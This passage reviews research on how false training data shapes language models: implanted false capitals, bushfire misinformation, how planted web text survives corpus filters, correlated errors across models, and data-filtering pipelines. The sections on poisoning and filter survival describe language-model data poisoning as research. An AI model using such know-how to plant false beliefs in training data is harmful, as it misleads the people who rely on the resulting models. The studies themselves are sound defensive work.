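A model that names the wrong capital may not use that mistake in other tasks. To test this, Tian and Rizoiu designed a game, *Guess the Capital*. A board shows eight cities, including a country's true capital and the false one from training. A player that follows a fixed rule asks the model seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities. Each city has its own pattern of correct answers, and the player picks the city whose pattern best matches the model's replies. Any two patterns differ in four places, so one wrong reply cannot change the choice.

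The researchers gave eight models 1,000 extra statements per country for 11 countries, either all false or all true. The direct test compared the probabilities of completing a sentence with the true capital and with the false one. The training data contained no examples of the game.

| Model | False capital preferred in direct tests | False city chosen in the game: truthful training | False city chosen in the game: false training | True city chosen in the game: truthful training | True city chosen in the game: false training |
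|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | 6.9% | 21.3% | 56.5% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 1.6% | 5.6% | 88.7% | 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2% | 1.8% | 4.9% | 91.4% | 87.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4% | 2.4% | 6.8% | 84.7% | 79.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 95.8% | 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% | 13.4% | 88.1% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% | 2.7% | 99.4% | 96.1% |
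| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 2.6% | 6.4% | 84.2% | 78.9% |

After training on false information, the models preferred the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of direct tests. But in the game, they led the player to the false city only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than after training on true information.

Part of this gap comes from the game's tolerance of single errors, but most of it is already present in the answers to single questions. On questions that separated the two capitals, the smallest Qwen model favoured the false side 42% of the time after false training, compared with 27% to 29% after truthful training. When asked to choose directly among the eight cities, it picked the false one 94.5% of the time. All the false statements followed a few sentence patterns, so the model may have learned to complete such sentences while still relying on older knowledge for other kinds of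 question. Allen-Zhu and Li's models also had difficulty using facts outside the wording in which they had learned them.

A model is more likely to use a false fact if it states that fact first. One Qwen model had learned that the capital of Chile is Berlin. It correctly answered the Chilean peso when asked only for Chile's currency, but when asked to name the capital first, it answered Berlin and then the euro. On 231 questions of this kind, three small models gave the answer for the false city 63 times when they named the capital first, and only once when they did not.

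Training on false documents also caused mistakes other than choosing the false city. Gemma's accuracy in the game fell by 26.4 points, but its choice of the false city rose by only 10.3 points. If some replies fit the true capital and others fit the false one, the replies together may best match a third city.

Training can also affect a model that still answers the direct question correctly. With 500 false statements per country, the smallest Qwen model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. But 26 of the 63 games in which the choice changed from the true city to the false one came from those 15 cases. In them, the true capital's average lead in log-probability per token had shrunk from 18.4 to 0.15. A test that records only which capital ranks first would not have detected this change.

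### Retraining on the truth

Later training without the false statements did not undo their effect. After Tian and Rizoiu continued training on text that did not mention the affected countries, models named the false capital on 146 of 165 prompts, up from 121. Training on the true statements restored the direct answers, but its effect on the game depended on how the false statements had entered the training data.

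In one study, the false statements had replaced the true ones. After retraining on the truth, the models preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct tests. But in the game, they led the player to the true city only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than the 12.5% expected from guessing. Models that were first trained on true statements and then given the same retraining led the player there 88.4% of the time.

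The models rarely chose the false capital. They had lost the ability to answer the yes-or-no questions, and said "true" about half the time whether or not that was correct. Before the retraining, they had still reached the true city on at least 81% of boards, so the retraining itself caused the failure, though only in models with earlier false training. Why it did so is unknown, and the result comes from three runs of one model with 1.5 billion parameters.

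In another study, the true statements stayed in the training data alongside the false ones. Retraining then restored the true capital in 98.8% of direct tests, and accuracy in the game fell only from 88.8% to 82.7%. These models did better in some runs and worse in others than retrained models that had never seen the false statements.

### A false story without its number

The experiments with capitals used very large doses of false statements, about 35% of the training tokens in the small Qwen models. Tian and Rizoiu also tested a smaller dose of real misinformation, from Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. The posts said that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson in New South Wales. In fact, police had taken legal action against 183 people for a range of offences and charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires.

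The researchers trained a Qwen model on text in which 100 passages from the false posts made up 1.76% of the tokens. They trained other models on corrected versions of the posts or only on neutral text. They then asked for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires, mostly in questions that did not mention arson. The models trained on the false posts claimed arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 for those trained on corrected posts and 1 of 36 for those trained on neutral text.

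Only seven of the 15 answers gave 183. Others said police had arrested 13, 18 or 133 people for arson. Searching for the false number would therefore have missed more than half of the false claims.

To find out what taught the models the story, the researchers varied the number and the wording separately.

| Training passages | Answers claiming arson arrests | Answers giving the number 183 |
|---|---|---|
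| 24 people charged | 0% | 0% |
| 183 people charged | 0% | 42% |
| 24 people arrested for arson | 58% | 0% |
| 183 people arrested for arson | 67% | 42% |

The model learned the story because of how the documents were worded, and the number of documents made little difference. Each row is based on only 12 answers, but the effect of the wording appeared in all three training runs.

The models' estimates remained inaccurate after they forgot the exact number. Replies giving 183 as the number of people charged fell from 22 of 48 early in training to 3 late in training, but many changed to 133, which is still far above 24. When a fixed rule checked whether the number exceeded 50 or 100, wrong decisions rose from 78 of 96 to 86. Replies from models trained on neutral text also led to 68 wrong decisions, so the false posts account for only part of the errors.

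Correct information in the prompt helped. When the researchers explained the difference between charges and other legal action, none of the 12 answers from the models trained on the false posts claimed arson arrests, although three still gave a wrong number of charges.

### What filters leave in the corpus

False documents can affect a model only if they survive data curation, the selection and filtering of text before training. Graf and colleagues estimated how often text that outsiders add to web pages survives curation. They used saved copies of pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive, and did not alter any live sites.

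About 3.4% of the pages carried text from outsiders. When the researchers replaced some of it with planted text, 72% of the planted text survived the step that extracts a page's main content. Of the pages that remained, 5.5% passed the filters of Dolma 3, an open training corpus. Together, these figures give an overall rate of 0.13%. By comparison, Wikipedia supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, but an attacker would have to try every page to reach the 0.13% rate.

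Unaltered pages passed the filters at a similar rate, 7.2%. The filters assess the language and quality of whole pages, so they removed most of the planted text along with the page around it, not because of its content. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training, and in another test this rewriting preserved about two thirds of the planted claims. Commercial developers may use stricter filters than the open ones tested here.

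Blocking known propaganda sites removes only some of the propaganda in a corpus. Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026), in *TildeOpen LLM*, used lists of such sites to filter the training data for a model that covers 34 European languages. They still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining Russian text. They then sorted the Russian documents by topic and removed groups about subjects such as war, history and geopolitics, which made up about 5% of the documents. This must also have removed accurate texts, so the 5% does not measure how much propaganda was left after the site filtering.

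In *SWARM* (2026), trained reviewers checked 2,183 search results in nine languages for support of recurring Russian propaganda narratives. A blocklist missed most of the documents that supported them, apparently because many appeared on mainstream sites. Language models that processed the documents' text did better, but the smaller ones often misclassified articles about a narrative as supporting it. Because the sample came from search results, it does not show how common such documents are in training data.

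Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, measured a broader category, state media, in actual training corpora. They found 118 million state media pages in FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two large collections of filtered web text. Removing duplicates across the whole collection would leave 58 million, about half. These pages are not necessarily false, since the category includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC, and the researchers did not check the articles for accuracy.

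State media supplied only 0.19% of English pages in 2025. But 93% of those pages came from outlets under government editorial control, up from 39% in 2013, partly because many independent broadcasters had begun to block web crawlers. State media's share is much higher in languages with little web text, at 7.8% of pages in Belarusian and 17.8% in Uyghur. A false claim that a few governments repeat could more easily become the most common version of an event in those languages than in English, because there would be far fewer competing accounts.

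## Broad data and agreement between separately trained models

If a few governments supply most of the text about an event, separately trained models will probably all repeat the governments' account. Their agreement would be poor evidence that the account is true, because it would come from the shared text. Agreement between models trained on broad data could be better evidence. Texts on many subjects depend on the same facts about the world, so models trained on different texts might learn the same facts because little else fits all of their training data.

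### Enough tasks to learn a general method

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, measured how many tasks a transformer must practise before it learns a method that also works on new ones. Their tasks are linear regression problems, in which a number y is a weighted sum of eight inputs plus random noise, and each task has its own weights. A training sequence contains 16 examples of one task, and the transformer predicts every y from the examples before it. Researchers call this in-context learning, because the transformer has to work out the task's weights from its prompt without changing its own parameters.

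The researchers drew M tasks at random and built all the training data from them. They then compared the transformer's predictions with those of two formulas. The discrete minimum mean squared error estimator, or dMMSE, is the best possible method if the M training tasks are the only ones that exist. It estimates the weights as an average over the known tasks,

ŵ = p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + … + p_M w_M,

where pᵢ is proportional to exp(−Eᵢ/2σ²), Eᵢ is the total squared error of task i on the examples so far, and σ² is the variance of the noise. Ridge regression is the best method if the weights can take any values from a normal distribution. It estimates

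ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where X and y contain the examples so far and I is the identity matrix. This is the ordinary least-squares fit, pulled slightly towards zero.

The two formulas give very different results on an unfamiliar task. Suppose there is only one weight, which was 1 or 3 in the training tasks and is 5 in the new one. With the noise variance of 0.25 used in the experiment, dMMSE estimates almost exactly 3, the nearer of the two training weights, after one example with x = 1 and y = 5, and more examples of the same kind won't change that. Ridge regression gives 4 after one such example and 4.7 after four.

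With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer's errors closely matched those of dMMSE. It did as well as possible on its training tasks and poorly on new ones. With more training tasks, its predictions moved towards those of ridge regression much faster than dMMSE's did, although dMMSE also improves on new tasks as the number of training tasks grows.

To locate the change more precisely, Raventós and colleagues kept the number of tasks fixed and trained on more sequences from each. With up to 2¹⁴ (16,384) tasks, the extra training tied the model more closely to those tasks, as one would expect. With 2¹⁵ (32,768) or more, it brought the predictions closer to ridge regression, even though a standard run already contained about 3,900 sequences per task. A smaller transformer had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks.

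Above the threshold, the transformer fitted the training tasks slightly less well than dMMSE would have, so it did not reach the lowest possible training loss. It did well on new tasks because it did not match the training distribution exactly. Why this happens is unclear. Weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, lowered the threshold, and extra capacity raised it in small models, so a model may learn the general method when remembering every task becomes too difficult. Imprecise memory does not fully explain the result, however, since the transformer also beat a version of dMMSE with deliberately blurred tasks.

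The number of tasks needed grew slowly as the problem got harder, roughly doubling from 2¹⁴ to 2¹⁵ and then to 2¹⁶ as the number of weights went from 8 to 16 and 32, although the space of possible tasks grows exponentially. Models trained on many tasks also ended up in the same region of parameter space as a model trained on unlimited tasks, while those trained on fewer than 2¹³ did not, so broad data led separate training runs to essentially the same solution. In this experiment, every task followed the same true form and the noise was random, so the general method was also the correct one. Nobody knows how to count tasks in ordinary text, so the threshold has no direct equivalent for language models.

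### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make a much broader claim in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They propose that neural networks trained on different data, for different purposes and even on different media are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In the analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and a good enough model of either would have to represent the objects they depict or describe.

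A representation here is the list of numbers that a network computes for an input. These numbers can't be compared directly between networks, so Huh and colleagues compare which inputs each network places close together. For each picture in a set of captioned pictures, they find the picture's ten nearest neighbours in a vision model and its caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language model. If the two lists have three picture-caption pairs in common, the score for that picture is 0.3. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average over all pictures. It is 1 for identical neighbourhoods and about 0.01 for unrelated ones in a set of 1,024 pairs.

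The main argument for convergence is that each additional task rules out some representations, so networks that perform many tasks are more likely to end up with similar ones. For example, a network that only has to recognize shapes can ignore colour, but it needs colour if it must also judge whether fruit is ripe. Huh and colleagues add that larger networks are better at finding the best representation, and that networks tend towards simple solutions, which narrows the choice further.

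Their evidence fits this argument. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were more similar to one another, while weak models differed in many ways. Language models that were better at predicting text also agreed more with vision models about which items belong together.

*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) tested the multitask argument under controlled conditions. Small transformers answered questions about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two of them or whether two lines between cities cross. The models received only code numbers for the cities, not their coordinates. Models trained on a single kind of question arranged the cities internally in very different ways. Models trained on two or three kinds had much more similar arrangements, with a similarity of about 0.85 out of 1 in most of the layers examined, even though the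 models being compared had no kind of question in common. Single-task models differed even when they answered accurately, so the convergence came from the variety of tasks rather than from better performance.

Park's models converged on a usable map because all the questions came from one. If someone had moved Paris to the Atlantic and generated every question from the altered map, the same argument predicts that the models would converge on the wrong location. Huh and colleagues' mathematical version of the hypothesis has the same implication. For an idealized learner that predicts which observations occur together, they show that the similarity between observations a and b approaches

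log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + a constant,

where P(a, b) is the probability that they occur together. Two things that appear together four times as often as chance would predict get a similarity of log 4, whether the learner sees pictures of them or reads about them. The proof assumes that each picture and each sentence captures an event completely. Under that assumption, the frequencies in the data are also the frequencies in the world. Web text breaks it whenever many pages repeat a myth, and learners trained on such text would converge on the myth's frequencies.

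Huh and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They suggest that false statements should become rarer as models grow, but only if the training data are diverse and lose little information about the world. Language and vision models may never fully agree, because a sentence can't fully describe a solar eclipse and a picture can't express a belief in free speech. Networks built for a single purpose may not converge either, and similar hardware and research fashions may explain some of the similarity between models. The highest agreement score between language and vision models was only 0.16, and the researchers leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or real disagreement.

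### Disputes over the measure

Later work has mostly confirmed that the scores rise with model size in the original setting, but has disputed what the rise means. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that large networks can look similar by chance. Some measures compare the similarities between all pairs of inputs, and their scores rise with the number of values in each representation even if two networks have nothing in common. Researchers also usually report the best match between any two layers, and deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, so a high score by chance is more likely.

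To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so they no longer belonged to the pictures, and recomputed the best match many times. They then rescaled the real score so that a level rarely exceeded by chance counts as zero. If that level is 0.30, a raw score of 0.37 becomes (0.37 − 0.30)/(1 − 0.30) = 0.10. After this correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for a standard global measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), but stayed near 0.85 for the nearest-neighbour score. The researchers conclude that models converge on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

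But neighbours in a small collection may not be very close. Among 1,024 pictures, the nearest match to a particular car may be any other vehicle. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million items, and the agreement score between a vision model and a language model dropped from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models or pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. When the researchers counted the nearest 1% of items as neighbours instead of the nearest ten, agreement between vision and language models was stable. The two kinds of model therefore seem to share broad categories but organize the details differently. Among recent language models, those with higher scores on reasoning benchmarks were no longer more similar to vision models.

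*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods. The researchers linked all items into the shortest possible network and found that larger models increasingly agree on which items are linked, though not on how far apart they are. But Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) calculate in *From Plato to Aristotle* that about 88% of the links shared by vision and language models connect an item to its nearest neighbour, so this test mostly measures the same thing as the neighbour score.

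Shi and colleagues also question the other two criticisms. Correcting the best match over all layers can remove a trend that is still present at a fixed layer, so whether models converge globally remains open. A larger collection also tests agreement at a finer scale, which explains at least part of the drop that Koepke and colleagues found. But as the collection grew, agreement between vision and language models fell steeply, agreement between vision models fell less, and agreement between language models that differed only in their random starting point hardly changed. The measurements are also sensitive to how the numbers are scaled. In one family of language models, a different scaling method changed the correlation with model size from 0.70 to −1.00.

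In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), language models with random parameters scored 0.864 on a similarity measure and trained ones scored 0.612, so part of the similarity must come from the networks' shared design rather than from data. By contrast, in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026), pairs of networks with different training histories reached the same accuracy but still differed in their inner layers and gave different answers to about 3% of inputs.

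The evidence that models converge on broad categories is stronger than the evidence that they converge on a single detailed model of reality. Even if they converged completely, that would not prove that the shared model is accurate. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes this philosophical objection, arguing that similar structure alone does not determine what a representation is about, and that some of the similarity may reflect spurious correlations.

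### Shared labels without a shared rule

Networks that memorize random labels show what happens when learners share data that contain no rule. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 networks on the CIFAR-10 photographs with their true labels and another 20 with random labels. Each photograph had the same random label for every network in the second group.

The networks trained on true labels largely agreed with each other on both the training photographs and new ones. Those trained on random labels agreed almost perfectly on the training photographs, but on new ones they disagreed more and more as training went on, even as each became more confident. Across many random starting points, the label these networks gave a new photograph was equally likely to be any of the ten classes. A third group, trained on images of random pixels, showed the same contrast.

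The networks labelled new photographs differently from one another because nothing in the data determined how to label photographs that fell between the memorized examples. This means they were not simply looking up the most similar training photograph in some common way, since they would then have agreed on new photographs too. With true labels, the pattern that links pictures to classes leads every network to label most new photographs the same way.

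Agreement on new inputs is therefore a sign that networks have learned some common structure. Attri and Guth cite earlier work by Jiang and colleagues in which the disagreement between separately trained networks closely tracked their error rate on new examples, so researchers can estimate that error rate without knowing the correct answers. But the estimate works only if the structure in the data is correct. The false rules in Krestnikov's mathematical text are as regular as the true ones, and two models that learned the same false rule would presumably give the same wrong answers to new problems.

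For language models, this suggests that isolated errors and systematic errors have different effects. If two models are trained on the same wrong birth date, both may repeat it, but it should not lead them to make the same errors about other people. But if both are trained on text that repeats a common misconception about how a disease spreads, they could give the same wrong answers to many questions that neither has seen before.

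### When two models give the same wrong answer

Two accurate language models will agree on most questions because both are right, so agreement alone is weak evidence that they share errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) therefore looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and measured how often they chose the same wrong option. They used published multiple-choice answers from 349 models on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face and 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard.

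| Leaderboard | Questions | Same wrong answer, if models chose among wrong options at random | Same wrong answer, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 12,032 | 12.7% | 42.3% |
| HELM | 14,042 | 33.3% | 60% |

Every pair of models on the first leaderboard, and 97.5% of pairs on the second, agreed more often than they would have by choosing answers at random. Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more than others. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even after Kim and colleagues took company and architecture into account. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

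Shared training text is a natural explanation for this agreement. Suppose that 60% of the web pages on a question repeat one misconception. If ten companies each train a model on a large sample of those pages, all ten models will give the misconception as their most probable answer, because they learned from the same set of pages. A better model matches the frequencies in the text more precisely, so a larger share of its remaining mistakes may come from the text.

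Kim and colleagues did not trace any errors to particular documents, and other causes probably contribute. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even two people who had read nothing in common would pick the same one more than a third of the time when both were wrong. Mistakes in the answer key would also raise measured agreement, especially between accurate models, because two models that both give the correct answer are then counted as making the same error.

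The shared errors matter in practice. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading others, weaker models scored too high because shared mistakes counted as correct. They also simulated 20 firms that each ranked job applicants with a randomly chosen language model and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the rankings were independent, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, would get none. Some of the difference may be justified, since some applicants are less suited to the job.

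### What a second model's agreement is worth

Agreement between two models is weaker evidence that an answer is correct when the models share errors. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent and spread evenly across the wrong options, both are right 64% of the time and both give the same wrong answer 1.3% of the time, so an answer they agree on is correct 98% of the time. If their errors instead have a correlation of 0.5, and they choose the same wrong option in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, both are right 72% of the time and both give the same wrong answer 7.2% of the time. An answer they agree on is then correct 91% of the time, which is still better than the 80% from one model alone.

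Correlations of this size occur among leading models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked language models to judge which of two responses was better. They calculated the effective number of independent judges with the same formula used for correlated voters.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Average error correlation | Effective number of judges | Accuracy of the majority |
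|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 smaller open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| 3 Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| 6 leading and 5 open-weight models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three leading models from different companies provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges, and their majority vote was barely more accurate than a typical one of the three. On this test, choosing models from different companies did not make their errors more independent, but combining leading models with weaker ones did, since the errors of those two groups had a correlation of only 0.07. The mixed group's vote was still less accurate than that of the three leading models alone, so the added independence did not make up for the weaker models' lower accuracy.

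Hossain and colleagues checked whether some comparisons were hard for all models. They adjusted for how the open-weight models did on each item, and the correlation among leading models on this test barely changed. The adjustment may miss items that mislead only strong models, so the cause of the correlation remains uncertain.

A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, and the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of questions, but counting votes could not identify which one.

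Models can also agree closely with each other without matching human judgement. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three language models classified the difficulties school pupils had in mathematics tutoring sessions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.76 to 0.78 with each other but only 0.52 to 0.60 with the consensus of human experts. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) compares which sentences models and human readers pick out of a document. In a typical document of 70 sentences, each reader and model picked 14. Two readers shared 4.1 of these, while two models shared 8.7. After correction for chance, models from 2026 agreed with each other about three times as much as models from 2024 did. Their agreement with readers also rose, but only to the level of agreement between readers.

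## Filtering and mixing web data

Developers of most language models start with the same raw material, web pages from archives such as Common Crawl, and discard most of it before training. If a filter removes false pages on a question more often than true ones, it can turn a false majority into a minority. Removing true pages more often can make the false pages a majority. Filtering also reduces the breadth of the training data, because it removes the facts and wording on each discarded page.

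### From web pages to training text

*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) presents a complete pipeline that later open corpora such as Nemotron-CC built on. The pipeline starts with 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl pages saved before 2023 and produces DCLM-Baseline, a dataset of 3.8 trillion tokens, or 1.6% of the original.

The pipeline starts by extracting readable text from each page's HTML, and the choice of extraction program affects how well the trained model performs. Models with 1.4 billion parameters scored 24.1 and 24.5 when trained on text from two dedicated programs, and 20.7 when trained on the ready-made text that Common Crawl supplies. This score, called Core, averages 22 tests, with 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect answers.

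Simple rules then remove pages that are not in English, are repetitive or contain hardly any common words such as "the" and "of". *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) applied such rules to a random sample of the same pages. The language rule alone kept 28% of the text, and all the rules together kept 13%.

Deduplication removes text that is nearly identical to other text in the collection. This prevents a mistaken article from counting a hundred times because it was copied a hundred times, but it does not catch the same claim in different words. Duplication can also be a sign of quality. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) found in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* that documents with many remaining duplicates in DCLM-Baseline were likely to be of higher quality.

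Next, a quality classifier scores every page, and the developers keep the top 10%. Li, Fang and colleagues used a small, fast classifier that looks at single words and pairs of words. They trained it on about 400,000 documents. Half were preferred text, drawn from a collection of instructions with answers and from popular posts on the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The other half were ordinary web pages that had passed the earlier steps.

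Finally, developers can mix the web text with other sources, such as books, scientific papers and computer code. For their largest model, Li, Fang and colleagues added collections of code and mathematics, bringing the total to 4.1 trillion tokens. No step in this pipeline checks whether a statement is true.

### What a quality score measures

A quality classifier of this kind estimates whether a page comes from the preferred text or from the ordinary web. As Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, explain, an ideal classifier would give page x the score

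s(x) = p_pref(x) / (p_pref(x) + p_web(x)),

where p_pref(x) is the probability of the page in the preferred text and p_web(x) its probability on the web. A page that is four times as probable in the preferred text scores 0.8. The formula contains no term for accuracy, so a well-written myth can score higher than a clumsy but correct forum post.

The score also favours pages unlike most of the web, and this matters more than likeness to the preferred text. Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters on text filtered with increasing strictness. As the filtering became stricter, the models generally did better on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. But with most choices of preferred text, they eventually got worse at predicting that same text. The researchers conclude that such filters help mainly by removing bad pages.

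Other classifiers learn from a language model's ratings. To build FineWeb-Edu, a widely used open corpus, its developers had a Llama model rate pages from 0 to 5 for educational value and trained a smaller model to predict the ratings. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) tested this classifier and two similar ones on 100,000 web pages. They had another language model rewrite each page in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information the same.

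Rewriting the pages raised their average FineWeb-Edu score from 1.19 to 1.49. Depending on the classifier, 5% to 7% of the pages reached the pass mark of 3 only after rewriting. These figures are approximate because the rewriting model may have changed some of the content. Language models trained on conflicting biographies also tend to favor the more formal version, so a false claim in encyclopedic prose could be more likely both to pass the filter and to be learned in training.

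Developers also choose the preferred text for its effect on test scores. *MiniCPM4* (2025) describes looking for examples that improve a language model's performance and then training a classifier to find more text like them. As a side effect, the classifier may favour the test questions themselves. According to *Gaperon* (2025), keeping only the 5% of documents that the DCLM classifier scores highest can make leaked test questions about 20 times as common in the training data. Leaks probably do not explain the main results for DCLM-Baseline, though. When Li, Fang and colleagues removed text that matched questions from two major benchmarks, their model's scores on both rose slightly.

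### Removing domains, toxic text and low scores

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, an early systematic study, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters on different versions of two datasets. C4 consists of web pages, and the Pile combines 22 sources. Their quality classifier gave higher scores to text that resembled Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. The table shows how removing text changed average question-answering performance after the researchers fine-tuned each model for the task.

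| Dataset | Text removed | Share left | Change in performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | Lowest quality scores | 91% | +2.5% |
| C4 | Lowest quality scores | 46% | +0.7% |
| C4 | Highest quality scores | 73% | −3.1% |
| C4 | Most toxic | 61% | −2.7% |
| C4 | Least toxic | 92% | +1.7% |
| The Pile | Common Crawl | 73% | −4.8% |
| The Pile | Books | 93% | −2.7% |
| The Pile | Medical papers (PubMed) | 85% | −1.2% |
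| The Pile | Wikipedia | 98% | −0.3% |
| The Pile | Code and mathematics | 81% | −0.1% |
| The Pile | Other academic text | 87% | +0.2% |

The quality scores did not reliably predict which subjects would benefit from filtering. Light filtering helped most with academic and biomedical questions, although the classifier gave academic and medical text low scores. Filtering reduced performance on questions about books, even though the classifier rated books highly. Removing toxic text made the models less likely to write insults and threats, but also worse at recognizing them.

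Training on a variety of topics often helped more than training on text that closely matched the test. Removing Common Crawl lowered performance on academic questions by 5.9%, while removing the academic text raised it by 2.2%. Longpre and colleagues suggest that broad web text already covers many academic subjects. The amount of text removed does not fully explain these results, since removing books did far more harm than removing the much larger collection of code. But none of the test questions required programming, so the experiment could not show what training on code is useful for.

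Accurate text can also go out of date. In a separate comparison, Longpre and colleagues found that each year between the pretraining data and the test lowered performance by 0.4 points on average, even after fine-tuning on text from the same period as the test.

### Filters compared under equal conditions

Differences between published models often reflect their design or training time as well as their data. Li, Fang and colleagues therefore kept the model, training method and number of training tokens the same and changed only the dataset. The table gives results for models with 1.4 billion parameters trained on data from several filters.

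| Filter added to the basic rules | Core score |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5 |
| Pages with the most important incoming links (PageRank) | 26.1 |
| Pages that a language model judges to be helpful | 28.6 |
| Pages that a small language model finds predictable | 29.0 |
| Word-based classifier | 30.2 |

PageRank, the filter that comes closest to measuring a page's standing with other sites, worked worse than no extra filter. Selecting pages that resemble a reputable source did not help much either. In models with 7 billion parameters, the classifier trained on instructions and Reddit explanations gave a score of 41.0. One trained to prefer Wikipedia gave 35.7, slightly below the 36.9 for RefinedWeb, an older dataset cleaned only with rules and deduplication. Keeping 20% of pages instead of 10% lowered the best classifier's score to 38.7.

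The same work compares DCLM-Baseline with FineWeb-Edu, again in models with 7 billion parameters. On MMLU, guessing gives 25%.

| Corpus | Text discarded | Training tokens | Core | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 91% of FineWeb | 140 billion | 38.7 | 26.3% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 98.4% of the raw pages | 140 billion | 44.1 | 38.3% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 91% of FineWeb | 280 billion | 41.9 | 37.3% |
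| DCLM-Baseline | 98.4% of the raw pages | 280 billion | 48.9 | 50.8% |

The shares of discarded text are not directly comparable, because FineWeb had already been filtered. Both corpora are much smaller than the web text they came from, but the choice between them had about as much effect as doubling the amount of training.

Adding trusted sources helped only when the web text was relatively poor. Li, Fang and colleagues replaced a third of the training text with Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, code and answers from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. The Core score rose by 2.2 points when the web text came from C4 and by 1.4 when it came from RefinedWeb, but fell by 1.2 when it came from DCLM-Baseline. Their tests mostly measure language understanding, so a mixture that lowers this score may still improve a model's programming.

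A higher MMLU score means a model answers more factual questions correctly. It does not prove that the filter removed false statements, because the model would also improve if the filter kept more text about school and university subjects.

### A scaling law with a term for quality

Researchers predict the loss of large models with scaling laws, formulas that they fit to many training runs. Subramanyam and colleagues add data quality to the best-known of these laws, called Chinchilla:

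L = A/N^α + B/(D^β Q^γ) + E.

L is the model's loss on new text, N its number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Q is the quality of the data, at most 1. E is the loss that remains however large the model and the dataset become. A and B set the size of the first two terms, and the exponents α, β and γ determine how quickly the loss falls as N, D and Q increase. When Q = 1, the formula is the Chinchilla law.

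To control Q, the researchers deliberately replaced half of the tokens in some C4 documents with random ones. Q was the share of undamaged documents, and it ranged from 0.5 to 1. They then trained a small language model on 100 million, 1 billion or 10 billion tokens of this data. In a second experiment, on English-to-German translation, they blanked out half of the tokens in some sentence pairs. Each task took 63 runs, with three for every combination of data size and quality.

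The fitted γ was 0.40 for language modelling and 0.17 for translation. Model size did not vary within either task, so the experiments do not test the first term of the formula.

The second term can also be written as B/(D × Q^(γ/β))^β, so the data are worth as much as D × Q^(γ/β) clean tokens. The fitted β was 0.40 for language modelling and 0.25 for translation, which makes γ/β about 1.0 and 0.7. If half of the documents are damaged, a corpus is therefore worth 50% of its size for language modelling and 62% for translation. (Random flips of half the labels in a two-class problem would leave nothing.)

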